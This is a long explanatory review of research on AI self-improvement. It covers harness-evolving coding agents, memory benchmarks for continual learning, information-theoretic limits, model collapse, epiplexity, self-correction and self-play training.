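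- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, gave the agent two test runs to compare instead of one failure. It might see two of its own failures, or its own failure beside another agent's success on the same task. A Qwen model with 35 billion weights went from 50.8 to 93.3 percent on Polyglot, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 96.9 percent with the same harness.
- Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed task scores from the loop, leaving only checks that each new agent was valid and could run. Their agent still rose from 60.0 to 85.6 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems.

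On the same benchmark, Ren and colleagues measured 86.7 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 88.3 percent for the Huxley version. Three quite different searches ended within three points of each other. All three may have been close to the limit of what this frozen model could do or what the benchmark could measure.

Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that a system with a frozen model eventually reaches a ceiling, but that the harness affects how much it can improve before then. Choosing the best of several answers can't solve a task that every agent fails, and in his tests all 30 agents from a single model family failed the same task. A new tool can help with such a task. For instance, a model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can write itself a calculator. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to measure this effect but hasn't run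 it.

### Can the improver improve?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turns test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts this procedure inside the code that the agent can edit. On Polyglot, the new system's score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent over 80 rounds, which is about as well as the old system did over the same number of rounds.

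They also ran it for 100 rounds on predicting which research papers a conference had accepted, and accuracy on new papers rose from zero to 71 percent. The starting score of zero doesn't measure the model's ability, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. An existing agent designed by people scored 63 percent. The old system reached 59 percent after people rewrote its fixed procedure for this task. The difference between 59 and 71 percent was not statistically significant, so this result doesn't establish that the editable procedure helped.

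To test the improver separately, Zhang and colleagues froze versions of it and let each produce agents for 50 rounds on the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. This is close to Sunehag's criterion, because the budget stays the same and only the improver differs. The original improver typically achieved no gains. Improvers that had evolved on paper review and robotics achieved large gains, and nearly all the benefit came from the improver, not from the agent it started with.

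That is the best evidence so far that changes to a harness can make the next changes better. But the first agent on the new task also scored zero because of its answer format, the same fault that earlier rounds had fixed in paper review. An improver that had learned to check formats would have had a large advantage. According to the paper, the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

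Practice on a narrow set of tasks can also produce an improver that works badly on others. In *FreeEvolve* (2026), the agent learned written procedures for improving harnesses. Procedures learned on a single benchmark helped on most other measures but lowered the average score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Learning from two benchmarks together raised every score. The improved harnesses transferred better, keeping an average gain of 5.3 points when the researchers switched to other models.

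### Do agents get better with experience?

A better harness helps an agent from its first day on a job. Human employees keep improving with experience, and two benchmarks from June 2026 test whether agents with memory do too.

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave agents long series of related problems with a hidden pattern to discover. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names and inconsistent units, such as some prices in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. The other five series cover software, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker.

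A strong model could score well here without learning anything, so the researchers also run each agent with no access to its earlier experience. The normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible one. An agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25 percent. These were the gains for three of the models:

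| Model | Full history in context | Notes the model keeps | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | Claude Code 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | Mem0 20.2, Codex 14.6, ACE 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results broadly support this, but Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant ones, tied with the full history, and Gemini did better with notes. The tests also favour the full history because each series has only a few dozen problems, and a memory system is most useful when the history no longer fits in the context.

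Even a perfect learner would fall short of 100 percent, because it has to answer the first questions before it has learned anything. So 25 percent shouldn't be read as a quarter of the learning that was possible, although *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reads it that way. Nobody knows what the best achievable figure is. The detailed results are still discouraging, because the top system clearly improved at sales forecasting and at mapping radio channels, but hardly at all on the disease studies, the software series or poker.

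Memory sometimes did harm. Some agents formed wrong beliefs early and kept them even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. Others drew general rules from coincidences. An agent that saves a false lesson will read it again in every session, whereas a frozen model with no memory at least starts fresh each time.

Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, examined whether the order and content of the tasks affect these results. They compared series in which later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones with series that don't guarantee such reuse. Good memory designs clearly outperformed bad ones when reuse was built in, but mostly not when it wasn't guaranteed. In the series without guaranteed reuse, and on new tasks outside the series, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents perform worse. So an agent's ability to learn from experience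 depends a good deal on whether that experience is relevant, and a real job may not provide the relevant experience that a benchmark can arrange.

Irrelevant lessons in an agent's memory can cancel out the useful ones. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, had an agent repair several kinds of code over 12 rounds. With one memory for all the tasks, it scored slightly below an agent that never learned. When the software loaded only lessons from the same kind of task, the agent scored 0.055 above the one that never learned, on a scale from 0 to 1.

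Another remedy is to check a lesson before saving it. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) gave the program that writes the notes read-only access to the environment, so it could check a claim about a database against the database itself. This raised scores on Continual Learning Bench and reduced repeated exploration. In *SCLATE* (2026), ten models worked through 346 rounds, and every kind of memory beat having none. Adding a separate memory system to a harness that already kept its own notes helped less reliably, and lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

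### Is this learning?

If learning means that experience improves later behaviour, then a frozen model with a memory file can learn, but most people expect learning to involve more than that. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* lists several abilities that go beyond recall, including revising old beliefs, combining new facts with existing knowledge, and using a fact when a question only hints that it matters. For example, an agent with a note that a client has moved to Tokyo can easily say where the client lives. But if asked to arrange a call for nine in the morning, it has to think to check the client's location first, whereas a person who knew about the move would probably just remember it.

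Notes can store procedures as well as facts and preferences, and these procedures can become more sophisticated with use. In Google Research's *ReasoningBank*, an agent's early notes on web browsing were reminders to do things like look for page links. Later notes included checking the active filters before assuming that it had seen all the results. Files can also hold programs, which are about as close as text gets to a stored skill, because an agent can run a program in a later session without understanding it. *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026), a small experiment, compared a memory containing code with one containing only prose. The two did about equally well on average, but the memory with code did better on later characters built from recurring parts.

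Other skills are harder to write down. The small model Qwen3-8B was poor at using the recursive method described above, even with instructions in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 examples of a larger model using the method on unrelated tasks. Its scores rose by a median of 28 percent, and it worked more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. Training had apparently given it some general skill at using the method that the instructions didn't convey. Such skill may not have to be stored in weights, since GPT-5 also improved a lot when its prompt included worked examples. But a thousand examples would be far too long to reread at the start of every session.

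*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a similar result from SIA, a system that can change both its harness and its weights. On a task of classifying Chinese legal texts, changes to the harness raised its score to 50 percent, and training the weights raised it to 70. A better search for harness changes might have got past 50 percent. SIA's developers also measured the gains on the same tasks it had practised on.

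The Bun port suggests how the two kinds of storage complement each other. PORTING.md worked because Claude already knew both languages, so the file only had to specify which of many possible translations to use. It would have been nearly useless to a model that had never seen Rust. But the lesson from the regression described earlier, that a certain Rust command is left out of release builds, fits in one sentence, so training a model to remember it would be a waste of effort.

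A direct comparison would give one model the same experience twice, once as notes and once as training, with the same budget for each. Continual Learning Bench would suit this comparison, but Asawa and colleagues haven't yet used it to test any method that updates weights. Until somebody does, it is hard to tell whether agents learned so little about poker because their weights were frozen or because they took bad notes.

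## Does a model need information from outside itself in order to improve?

A model can store a lesson in notes or in its weights, but it first has to get the lesson from somewhere. In the Bun port, the lessons came from a compiler and about 60,000 tests. A model that could learn only from text it had written itself might have no lessons to store.

A harness can send the model prompts, so the need for a human prompt isn't a real obstacle. The important questions are whether the model can learn anything from its own output and what it can't learn without fresh evidence.

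### Training a copy on a copy

Suppose a developer trains a new model only to imitate its predecessor. When asked for the capital of Australia, the predecessor answers Canberra 60 percent of the time and Sydney 40 percent. The developer collects a million of these answers and trains the new model to predict them.

If the predecessor gives answer $x$ with probability $Q(x)$ and the successor gives it with probability $R(x)$, the successor's average prediction error in bits is

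$$-\sum_x Q(x)\log_2 R(x) = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The first term on the right is the predecessor's uncertainty, which the successor can't change. The second measures how far the two models differ. It is zero when $R = Q$ and positive otherwise, so the successor with the lowest error is an exact copy. In the example, a copy has an error of 0.97 bits per answer. A better-informed successor that answered Canberra 90 percent of the time would have an error of 1.42 bits, and training would push it back towards Sydney.

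This is true for a network of any size or design, provided that the successor trains on everything the predecessor writes. If the developer first removes every answer that contradicts an atlas, only Canberra remains, and a successor that imitates the remaining answers is more accurate than its predecessor. Both answers were old patterns, so a model's own output can be used to improve it even if, as Kimuya and colleagues claim, that output only recombines old patterns.

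### The data-processing inequality

The atlas brought in information about Australia. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, describes what is possible without such a source. Let $M$ be some fact about the world, $X$ the data a system has about it, and $Y$ anything the system computes from $X$ without consulting $M$ again. Then

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other.

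For example, suppose a blurry photograph of a number plate leaves one digit equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. Identifying one digit out of ten takes 3.32 bits, and the photograph provides 2.32, so one bit is missing. Software can sharpen the picture until it shows a crisp 8, but it might have done the same if the plate had a 3. Sharpening the picture a thousand times, or training a network on the sharpened versions, can't recover the missing bit. A second photograph or a registration database could, because each contains information about the car that didn't come from the first photograph.

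A model's training data are like the photograph. If they don't determine what the maintainers of a date library changed last month, the model's own writing can't determine it either. In this sense, Manning was right that training on a model's own output adds no new information. But it doesn't necessarily follow that a model trained this way can't improve.

### Zenil's argument and its revision

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Zenil used results of this kind to argue against a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence. He argued that a singularity requires increasingly autonomous systems, so the share of a model's training signal that comes from outside would shrink towards zero over successive rounds of training. He claimed to prove that the models would then degenerate, losing diversity and drifting away from the truth.

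Zenil later revised the paper with two co-authors, and the new version calls the earlier formulation "too strong". A simple model shows why. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q_t$ the model's distribution, and suppose the model learns each round's mixture perfectly:

$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t, \qquad Q_{t+1} - P = (1-\alpha_t)(Q_t - P)$$

Each round removes a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the remaining error. Counting $t$ from zero, here are two schedules in which the outside share vanishes:

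| Round | Outside share, $1/(t+2)$ | Error left | Outside share, $1/(t+2)^2$ | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 9th | 10% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 99th | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 50.5% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Under the first schedule, the remaining error is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which shrinks to zero. Under the second, the corrections shrink so quickly that half the error remains forever. Unless some round uses only outside signal, the error disappears if and only if the shares add up to infinity. The sum ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, while ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + … comes to only 0.645. A share that shrinks toward zero can therefore still provide enough correction in total. Even under the second schedule, the model stalls rather than degenerates, and it ends up closer to the truth than it started.

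Real models learn from a limited number of samples, which adds another kind of error. Measure diversity by $V$, the chance that two random outputs differ, and suppose that each generation copies the frequencies in $N$ samples from the last one. Then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)V_t$$

For example, a bag holds five red and five blue marbles. You draw a marble, note its colour and put it back. After ten draws, you replace the bag's contents with ten marbles matching the colours you drew. If you repeat this process, expected diversity falls from 0.5 to 0.45 after one round and to about 0.17 after ten. Eventually all the marbles are the same colour, with red and blue equally likely. Likewise, enough rounds of copying would make the model that was unsure about Australia more confident but no more accurate on average. It would become certain of Canberra with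 probability 60 percent and certain of Sydney with probability 40 percent.

With a million samples per generation, average diversity would take about 693,000 generations to halve. Rare outputs can disappear much sooner. An answer the model gives once in a million times has a 37 percent chance of being missing from the next generation's samples. A neural network can sometimes fill such gaps by generalising, which this calculation leaves out. If the number of samples per generation grows fast enough, most of the diversity survives indefinitely.

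The revised paper also combines the two calculations. Suppose round $t$ has $(t+2)^2$ samples, of which a share of $1/(t+2)$ comes from outside. The first round has about two outside examples out of four, and the 99th has about 100 out of 10,000. The share falls towards zero, but the number of outside examples keeps rising and the model converges on the truth.

### Autonomy and closure

The revised paper focuses less on a shrinking share of outside signal than on "epistemic closure", in which the model's own beliefs increasingly determine its data, training targets and scores. An autonomous system could avoid this by designing experiments or sending proofs to a proof checker, even if it worked for years without involving a person. The January version already counted outputs approved by an external verifier as outside signal, so its theorems never showed that a system working without people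 must run out of such signal.

Zenil and his co-authors tested whether a program could work out 48 hidden rules for producing sequences of zeros and ones, given the first eight digits of each sequence. Over 14 rounds, one version added its own predictions to its evidence, and its accuracy on later digits stayed at about 54 percent, close to guessing. A second version received one true digit per round from a random position and reached 99 percent. A third, which requested the digit it was least sure about, reached 100 percent. All three always agreed with the evidence they had accepted, so this agreement was no sign of progress. The paper calls the source of true digits a "verifier", but it also supplied 14 correct answers. The experiment therefore mostly confirms that more data help, and it doesn't measure what a system could gain from a checker that only accepts or rejects answers.

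The paper's subtitle still makes a singularity depend on "symbolic model synthesis", which means constructing explicit, testable programs or equations that explain the data. Zenil has a stake in this, since he helped develop the three methods the paper recommends for it and is affiliated with a company, Oxford Immune Algorithmics. The evidence for these methods is mixed. In a second experiment, programs that searched a list of 11,250 candidate rules predicted later digits better than a small transformer trained only on the 16 digits observed. But giving every matching candidate equal weight worked best, with 75 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for a weighting based on one of Zenil's complexity measures and 54 percent for the transformer. The search programs also had an advantage because the right rule was always on their list. The revised paper accepts that a neural network could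 do the same kind of search internally, which makes its conclusion much less specific to symbolic methods.

### Model collapse

Researchers have observed some of this degeneration in real models. Model collapse is the loss of diversity or accuracy when successive models train on their predecessors' output. The best-known experiments are in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., Nature, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for each 64-token passage in the training set, and the researchers trained the next model on those continuations. They continued this process for nine generations.

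They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations were trained without any of the original text. When each generation's training data included a random 10 percent of the original text, the models deteriorated only slightly.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three sources of error that compound over generations. Finite samples miss rare events, as with the marbles. A network may also be unable to represent the true distribution exactly, and training may not find the best weights. Rare cases disappear in early collapse, and by late collapse the outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often hardly vary. The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the collapse worse because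 it looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out rare ones.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied to an earlier version of this work in April 2024, before the Nature article came out. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* pointed out that most such experiments replaced the old data with new synthetic data in every generation. The researchers trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. When they replaced the data, prediction error rose with each generation, and by the eighth a model was writing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". The error stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and added each new synthetic batch to them. When they replaced the data but made each synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one, error still rose, but more slowly.

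GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original stories, so a fixed set of good examples, not human authorship, protected the models.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for linear regression. Suppose each generation fits a line to data and then produces new data from that line, with fresh noise. If $e_i$ is the fitting error caused by the noise in batch $i$, and all batches are the same size, the total error after $n$ generations is

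$$\text{replacing: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \qquad\qquad \text{accumulating: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_i}{i}$$

When the data accumulate, batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the dataset on arrival, so it moves the line only $1/i$ as far. Since the errors are independent, their squares add up. As multiples of the first generation's expected squared error, the totals are:

| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Keep everything |
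|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The last column never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that this limit also applies beyond linear regression.

The original data's share of the growing dataset falls from a half to a third to a quarter and so on, following the first schedule from Zenil's model. This share approaches zero without causing collapse. The error settles at 1.64 rather than zero because the models keep reusing one original sample, including its mistakes, whereas Zenil's calculation assumes access to the true distribution in every round. *Position* (2025), a paper on the conflicting definitions of model collapse, likewise notes that a well-known stability condition, a constant share of real data, is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary.

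Keeping the old data doesn't solve everything. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests on pictures of faces, the error still rose, though much more slowly than when synthetic data replaced the old data, and details such as glasses tended to disappear. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, for a simplified type of network, that mixing real and synthetic data generally leaves extra error unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. It also finds that the harm is greater for larger models when the synthetic data are clearly wrong. But it mainly compares a mixed dataset with an equally large one of only real examples. Replacing good examples with flawed ones lowers accuracy, and this can happen without the error growing without limit, so the two results don't really conflict.

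*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) still described collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. This is a reasonable warning against training a model only on unfiltered text from its predecessor, but it is less relevant to a developer who can keep the original data and check new data before using it. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (October 2026), experiments have found that a verified selection of synthetic data can work much better than the unfiltered set, and in some settings it beat the full human-written dataset.

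Manning's claim that training a model on its own output tends to degrade it therefore holds for indiscriminate training in which each generation replaces the last, but not for all model lineages.

### What computation can add

Even with those results, filtering and storage can't get around the data-processing inequality. It limits what a system can know about a fact, given its data, but the limit is the same however much or little work the system has done to understand those data.

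For example, the number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone who has the number already has full information about its factors, in the theorem's sense, because only one pair is possible. Most people still have to do some arithmetic to find 83 and 97. The calculation adds no information in this sense, but it helps anyone who needs the factors.

Zenil's revised paper gives a small example of a search with limited time, in which a system's files contain eight positions and one of them holds the answer. Identifying the right position takes three bits of information, all of which are already in the files. If the system has time to inspect only four positions, it finds the answer half the time. Otherwise, four possibilities remain, which is two bits of uncertainty. On average, one bit is left, so the system has gained two of the three. With more time, it could gain the third without new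 data.

Games are the most impressive example of a model improving with little outside information. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, was given the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself, so all the games it learned from were synthetic data. The rules are short, but in principle they determine the right move in every position, so a computer with unlimited time would learn nothing from practice. AlphaZero became superhuman through practice because its time was limited.

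In the January version, Zenil replied that AlphaZero depends on the rules of the game as a perfect verifier of who has won, and that no such verifier exists for open-ended language or the physical world. This is a serious objection to treating chess as typical, but it concerns the quality of the feedback and doesn't show that a system needs new information.

### Epiplexity

Ordinary information theory can't describe what AlphaZero gained, since it treats everything that follows from the rules as already known. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for learners with limited computing time. Among all the programs $P$ that can run within a time limit $T$, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

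$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big] \Big\}$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to record what the program can't predict. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure a learner with this much time can extract. The bits in the second term count as noise for that learner, even if a faster computer could predict them.

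Computation can create either kind. A random-number generator can expand a 128-bit seed into a million digits that look random to anyone without the seed. Those digits contain a lot of apparent information but almost nothing to learn.

Finzi and colleagues compared three cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Each rule takes only eight bits to write down. The researchers ran each rule for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first:

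- **Rule 15** sets each cell to the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. After 48 steps, the pattern has simply moved along, and the models learned this almost at once.
- **Rule 30** scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models made no progress at all.
- **Rule 54** produces shapes that move and collide. The models kept improving as they got more computation, and the data had high epiplexity.

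So the amount a model can learn from synthetic data depends heavily on the process that generates them. Finzi and colleagues recommend processes that a learner can't easily run backwards. Rule 15 doesn't qualify, because shifting the pattern back is trivial. Rule 30 does, but that isn't enough for a model to learn much from its data.

### Learning more than the source knew

Next-token prediction can also require abilities that were not used to write the text. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery that names the killer near the end. To predict the name, a model has to infer from the clues who did it, whereas the novelist could choose the killer first and plant the clues afterwards.

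To test this, they ran rule 30 for four steps, few enough for a model to learn to predict the result, and hid some of the starting cells. The program that produced the data only had to delete those cells, but the model had to infer them from the result. It learned to do so, although the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

They found a similar effect in records of chess games. One model saw the moves followed by the final position, and another saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led there. The second task was harder, and the model trained on it learned more structure. After further training, both models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the second model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

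This suggests a way around the self-imitation result. Suppose a model can differentiate formulas reliably but is bad at integration, which is the reverse operation. It can write a million formulas, differentiate each one, and train a successor to recover each formula from its derivative. Every example comes from the predecessor, yet the successor could become much better at integration. The self-imitation result doesn't apply because the successor learns from the predecessor's correct derivatives, not from its bad answers to integration problems.

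Epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, not whether that structure is useful. A model could learn a great deal about colliding shapes in rule 54 without getting better at writing software. More computation can even reduce epiplexity. In another test on rule 54, a model with enough computation to simulate the steps one by one suddenly did better with a much simpler program, and the measured epiplexity dropped.

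The theory is also less developed than the examples might suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow at least logarithmically with the size of the data, which is a very slow rate, and their proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't rule out such functions, because the new algorithm is still slower than any polynomial. Their direct measurements of text, chess and images used models with at most 160 million weights. The work therefore explains how a model could learn from its own computation, but it doesn't predict how much a large model would learn this way.

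### Which needs are theorems?

A system needs outside information to learn facts that its data and rules do not determine. For example, no amount of reasoning will reveal how a coin landed in another room. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality and applies to every architecture.

Whether a new training method beats the old one depends largely on the code, the data and the behaviour of the chips. A lineage of models that already has all three can find out by running the experiment, which may cost millions of dollars in computing time but doesn't require new text from people. By contrast, nobody has a set of rules from which a computer could work out whether a new drug is safe.

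A model also needs some criterion of success, because copying alone has no preferred direction. In the marble example, red and blue are equally likely to take over, and neither outcome is an improvement unless somebody wanted one of the colours. If someone swaps one blue marble for a red one before every round, the bag always ends up red. Similarly, any reliable improvement from self-generated data depends on a step that treats good and bad outputs differently.

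This criterion doesn't have to come from outside in every round. The rules of chess were part of AlphaZero's program from the start, and they never changed to suit its style of play. A criterion that always agrees with the model's current answers would be useless because it would bring back the copying problem. For criteria between these extremes, the theorems don't specify how accurate they have to be or whether a model's own judgement could be good enough, so researchers have run experiments in which models set and mark their own tasks.

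## How far do models get when they set and mark their own work?

Without an answer key, a model can still compare its answers with one another or reread them to look for mistakes. In early experiments, rereading often made the answers worse.

### Can a model correct its own mistakes?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 got 95.5 percent right at first, 91.5 percent after one review and 89.0 percent after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one review. The GPT-4 tests used only 200 questions, so a four-point drop is eight questions, but all four models in the study scored lower on arithmetic after reviewing their answers than they had at first.

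Earlier papers had reported gains from much the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the use of an answer key. The earlier experiments stopped the review as soon as the key showed an answer was right, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. GPT-4's arithmetic score rose to 97.5 percent with the key, but without it GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

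Voting worked much better than reviewing. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 76.7 to 88.2 percent when it answered each arithmetic problem nine times and the software took the most common answer. Letting copies of the model debate each other, with the same number of answers, gave only 83.0 percent. Voting needs no outside information and works because right answers match while wrong ones tend to differ. It fails on problems where the model usually makes the same mistake.

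Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, are better at catching errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted mistakes in the middle of a model's reasoning. The small model Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered in 42.7 percent of cases on school arithmetic and 81.9 percent on harder mathematics. R1-family models rarely corrected a planted arithmetic error in writing, but in 55 to 78 percent of cases they still gave the right final answer while leaving the error in their reasoning text.

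A planted error may be easier to notice than one the model made itself. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested older models and found that the weaker ones corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that a strong model avoids the easy mistakes, so the ones it still makes are harder to fix.

Fixing a wrong answer also seems easier than recognizing that it is wrong. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models wrote their reasoning as separate steps, looked for the faulty one and started again from the last good step. When a perfect checker flagged the wrong answers for them, this improved their results by 15 to 31 percent.

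### Choosing among answers with an imperfect judge

A model can improve by selecting from its own work only if it is better at judging answers than at producing them. This is plausible for many tasks. For example, checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, while finding the factors of 8,051 takes many more steps.

Suppose a model gets 40 percent of its answers right. It then checks them, accepting 80 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 64 percent of the time. If the model writes five answers and picks one at random from those it accepted (or from all five if it accepted none), it will be right 62.5 percent of the time. Even with a thousand answers, it would be right only 64 percent of the time. With a perfect checker, it would be right 92 percent of the time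 with just five answers.

If a successor is then trained to imitate the accepted answers, and the process is repeated with the same judge, the result depends on which wrong answers the judge accepts. It might be equally likely to accept any of the 60. Or 50 of them might be careless slips, which it accepts 17 percent of the time, and the other 10 might repeat one convincing misconception, which it accepts 95 percent of the time. In both cases, it accepts 18 of the 60 in the first round.

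| Round | Accuracy if all errors fool the judge equally | Accuracy if one misconception fools it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 83% | 71% |
| 3 | 93% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 42% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 11% |

So an imperfect judge can in principle bring a model close to perfect accuracy, provided its errors are spread evenly. But if the judge scores one wrong answer slightly higher than the right one, that answer eventually displaces the right one. A developer who stopped after two rounds would see accuracy rise from 40 to 71 percent and have no reason to suspect a problem. A model judging its own work is especially at risk, because a misconception that leads it to a wrong answer will probably also make that answer look right.

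### Fitting a curve to self-improvement

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how far this kind of training can improve a model. In their experiments, a model writes several answers to each problem and scores them. The software discards low-scoring answers, keeps the one the model is most confident in, and trains the model to write more answers like it.

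They track two quantities. $U_s$ is the model's average uncertainty about an ordinary answer (minus the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer), and $U_v$ is its uncertainty about the selected answer. Lower is better for both. The gap between them drives the improvement:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E = k\,(U_s - U_v) - b$$

Here $t$ counts training rounds, and $\alpha$, $\beta$, $k$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers estimate from data, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. The solution is an exponential curve that levels off:

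$$U_s(t) = U_{s,\infty} + \frac{\alpha\delta}{\alpha-\beta}\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}, \qquad U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha\delta}{\alpha-\beta}, \qquad \delta = U_{s,0} - U_{v,0} - \frac{b}{k}$$

For example, let $U_s$ start at 1.0 and $U_v$ at 0.6, with $k = 1$, $b = 0$, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Both quantities then approach 0.4, and the remaining distance halves about every 3.5 rounds. If the judge never improved ($\beta = 0$), $U_s$ would approach 0.6, the judge's starting value.

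Over ten rounds, the curves fitted the small model Phi-4-mini's measured uncertainties well ($R^2$ above 0.9). Without an answer key, the model's accuracy rose from 30.3 to 45.1 percent on competition mathematics and from 73.4 to 88.5 percent on school arithmetic. These gains are large, but Sun and colleagues measured them on the same problems the model had practised on.

The good fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because an exponential with three adjustable constants will fit almost any ten points that fall and then flatten. The equations also oddly imply that a solver that starts out worse can end up better than one that starts out ahead. If $U_s$ starts at 1.2 instead of 1.0 and everything else stays the same, it ends at 0.3. And $U$ measures confidence, which a model can also gain by becoming surer of its mistakes.

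The experiments suggest that the gains run out. Sun and colleagues compared versions of a 1-billion-weight model from different stages of its training. The fitted constant $\alpha$, which measures how strongly the gap drives the solver, was 146.3 for the least trained version and 16.0 for one that had already been through reinforcement learning. If larger models behave the same way, a company's finished model has already had much of the improvement this method can provide.

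In some cases, outside data improved the models more than self-training alone. Replacing some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, added 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B on competition mathematics. On arithmetic, it added 0.1 points for Phi and lowered Llama's score by 0.8, probably because DeepSeek's own score of 91.2 percent was barely above what the small models had reached by themselves. Llama reached 53.5 percent on competition mathematics when the outside answers came early and 51.3 percent when they came late. That 2.2-point difference is large next to a gain of 3.4 points, although the theory predicts that timing hardly matters.

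### Self-play without human exercises

In all these experiments, people wrote the problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own:

1. The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice. The software discards any program that crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives two different outputs.
3. The model sees part of the exercise and has to supply the rest. It might predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
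4. Python checks the solution, and reinforcement learning updates the model both as a setter of exercises and as a solver.

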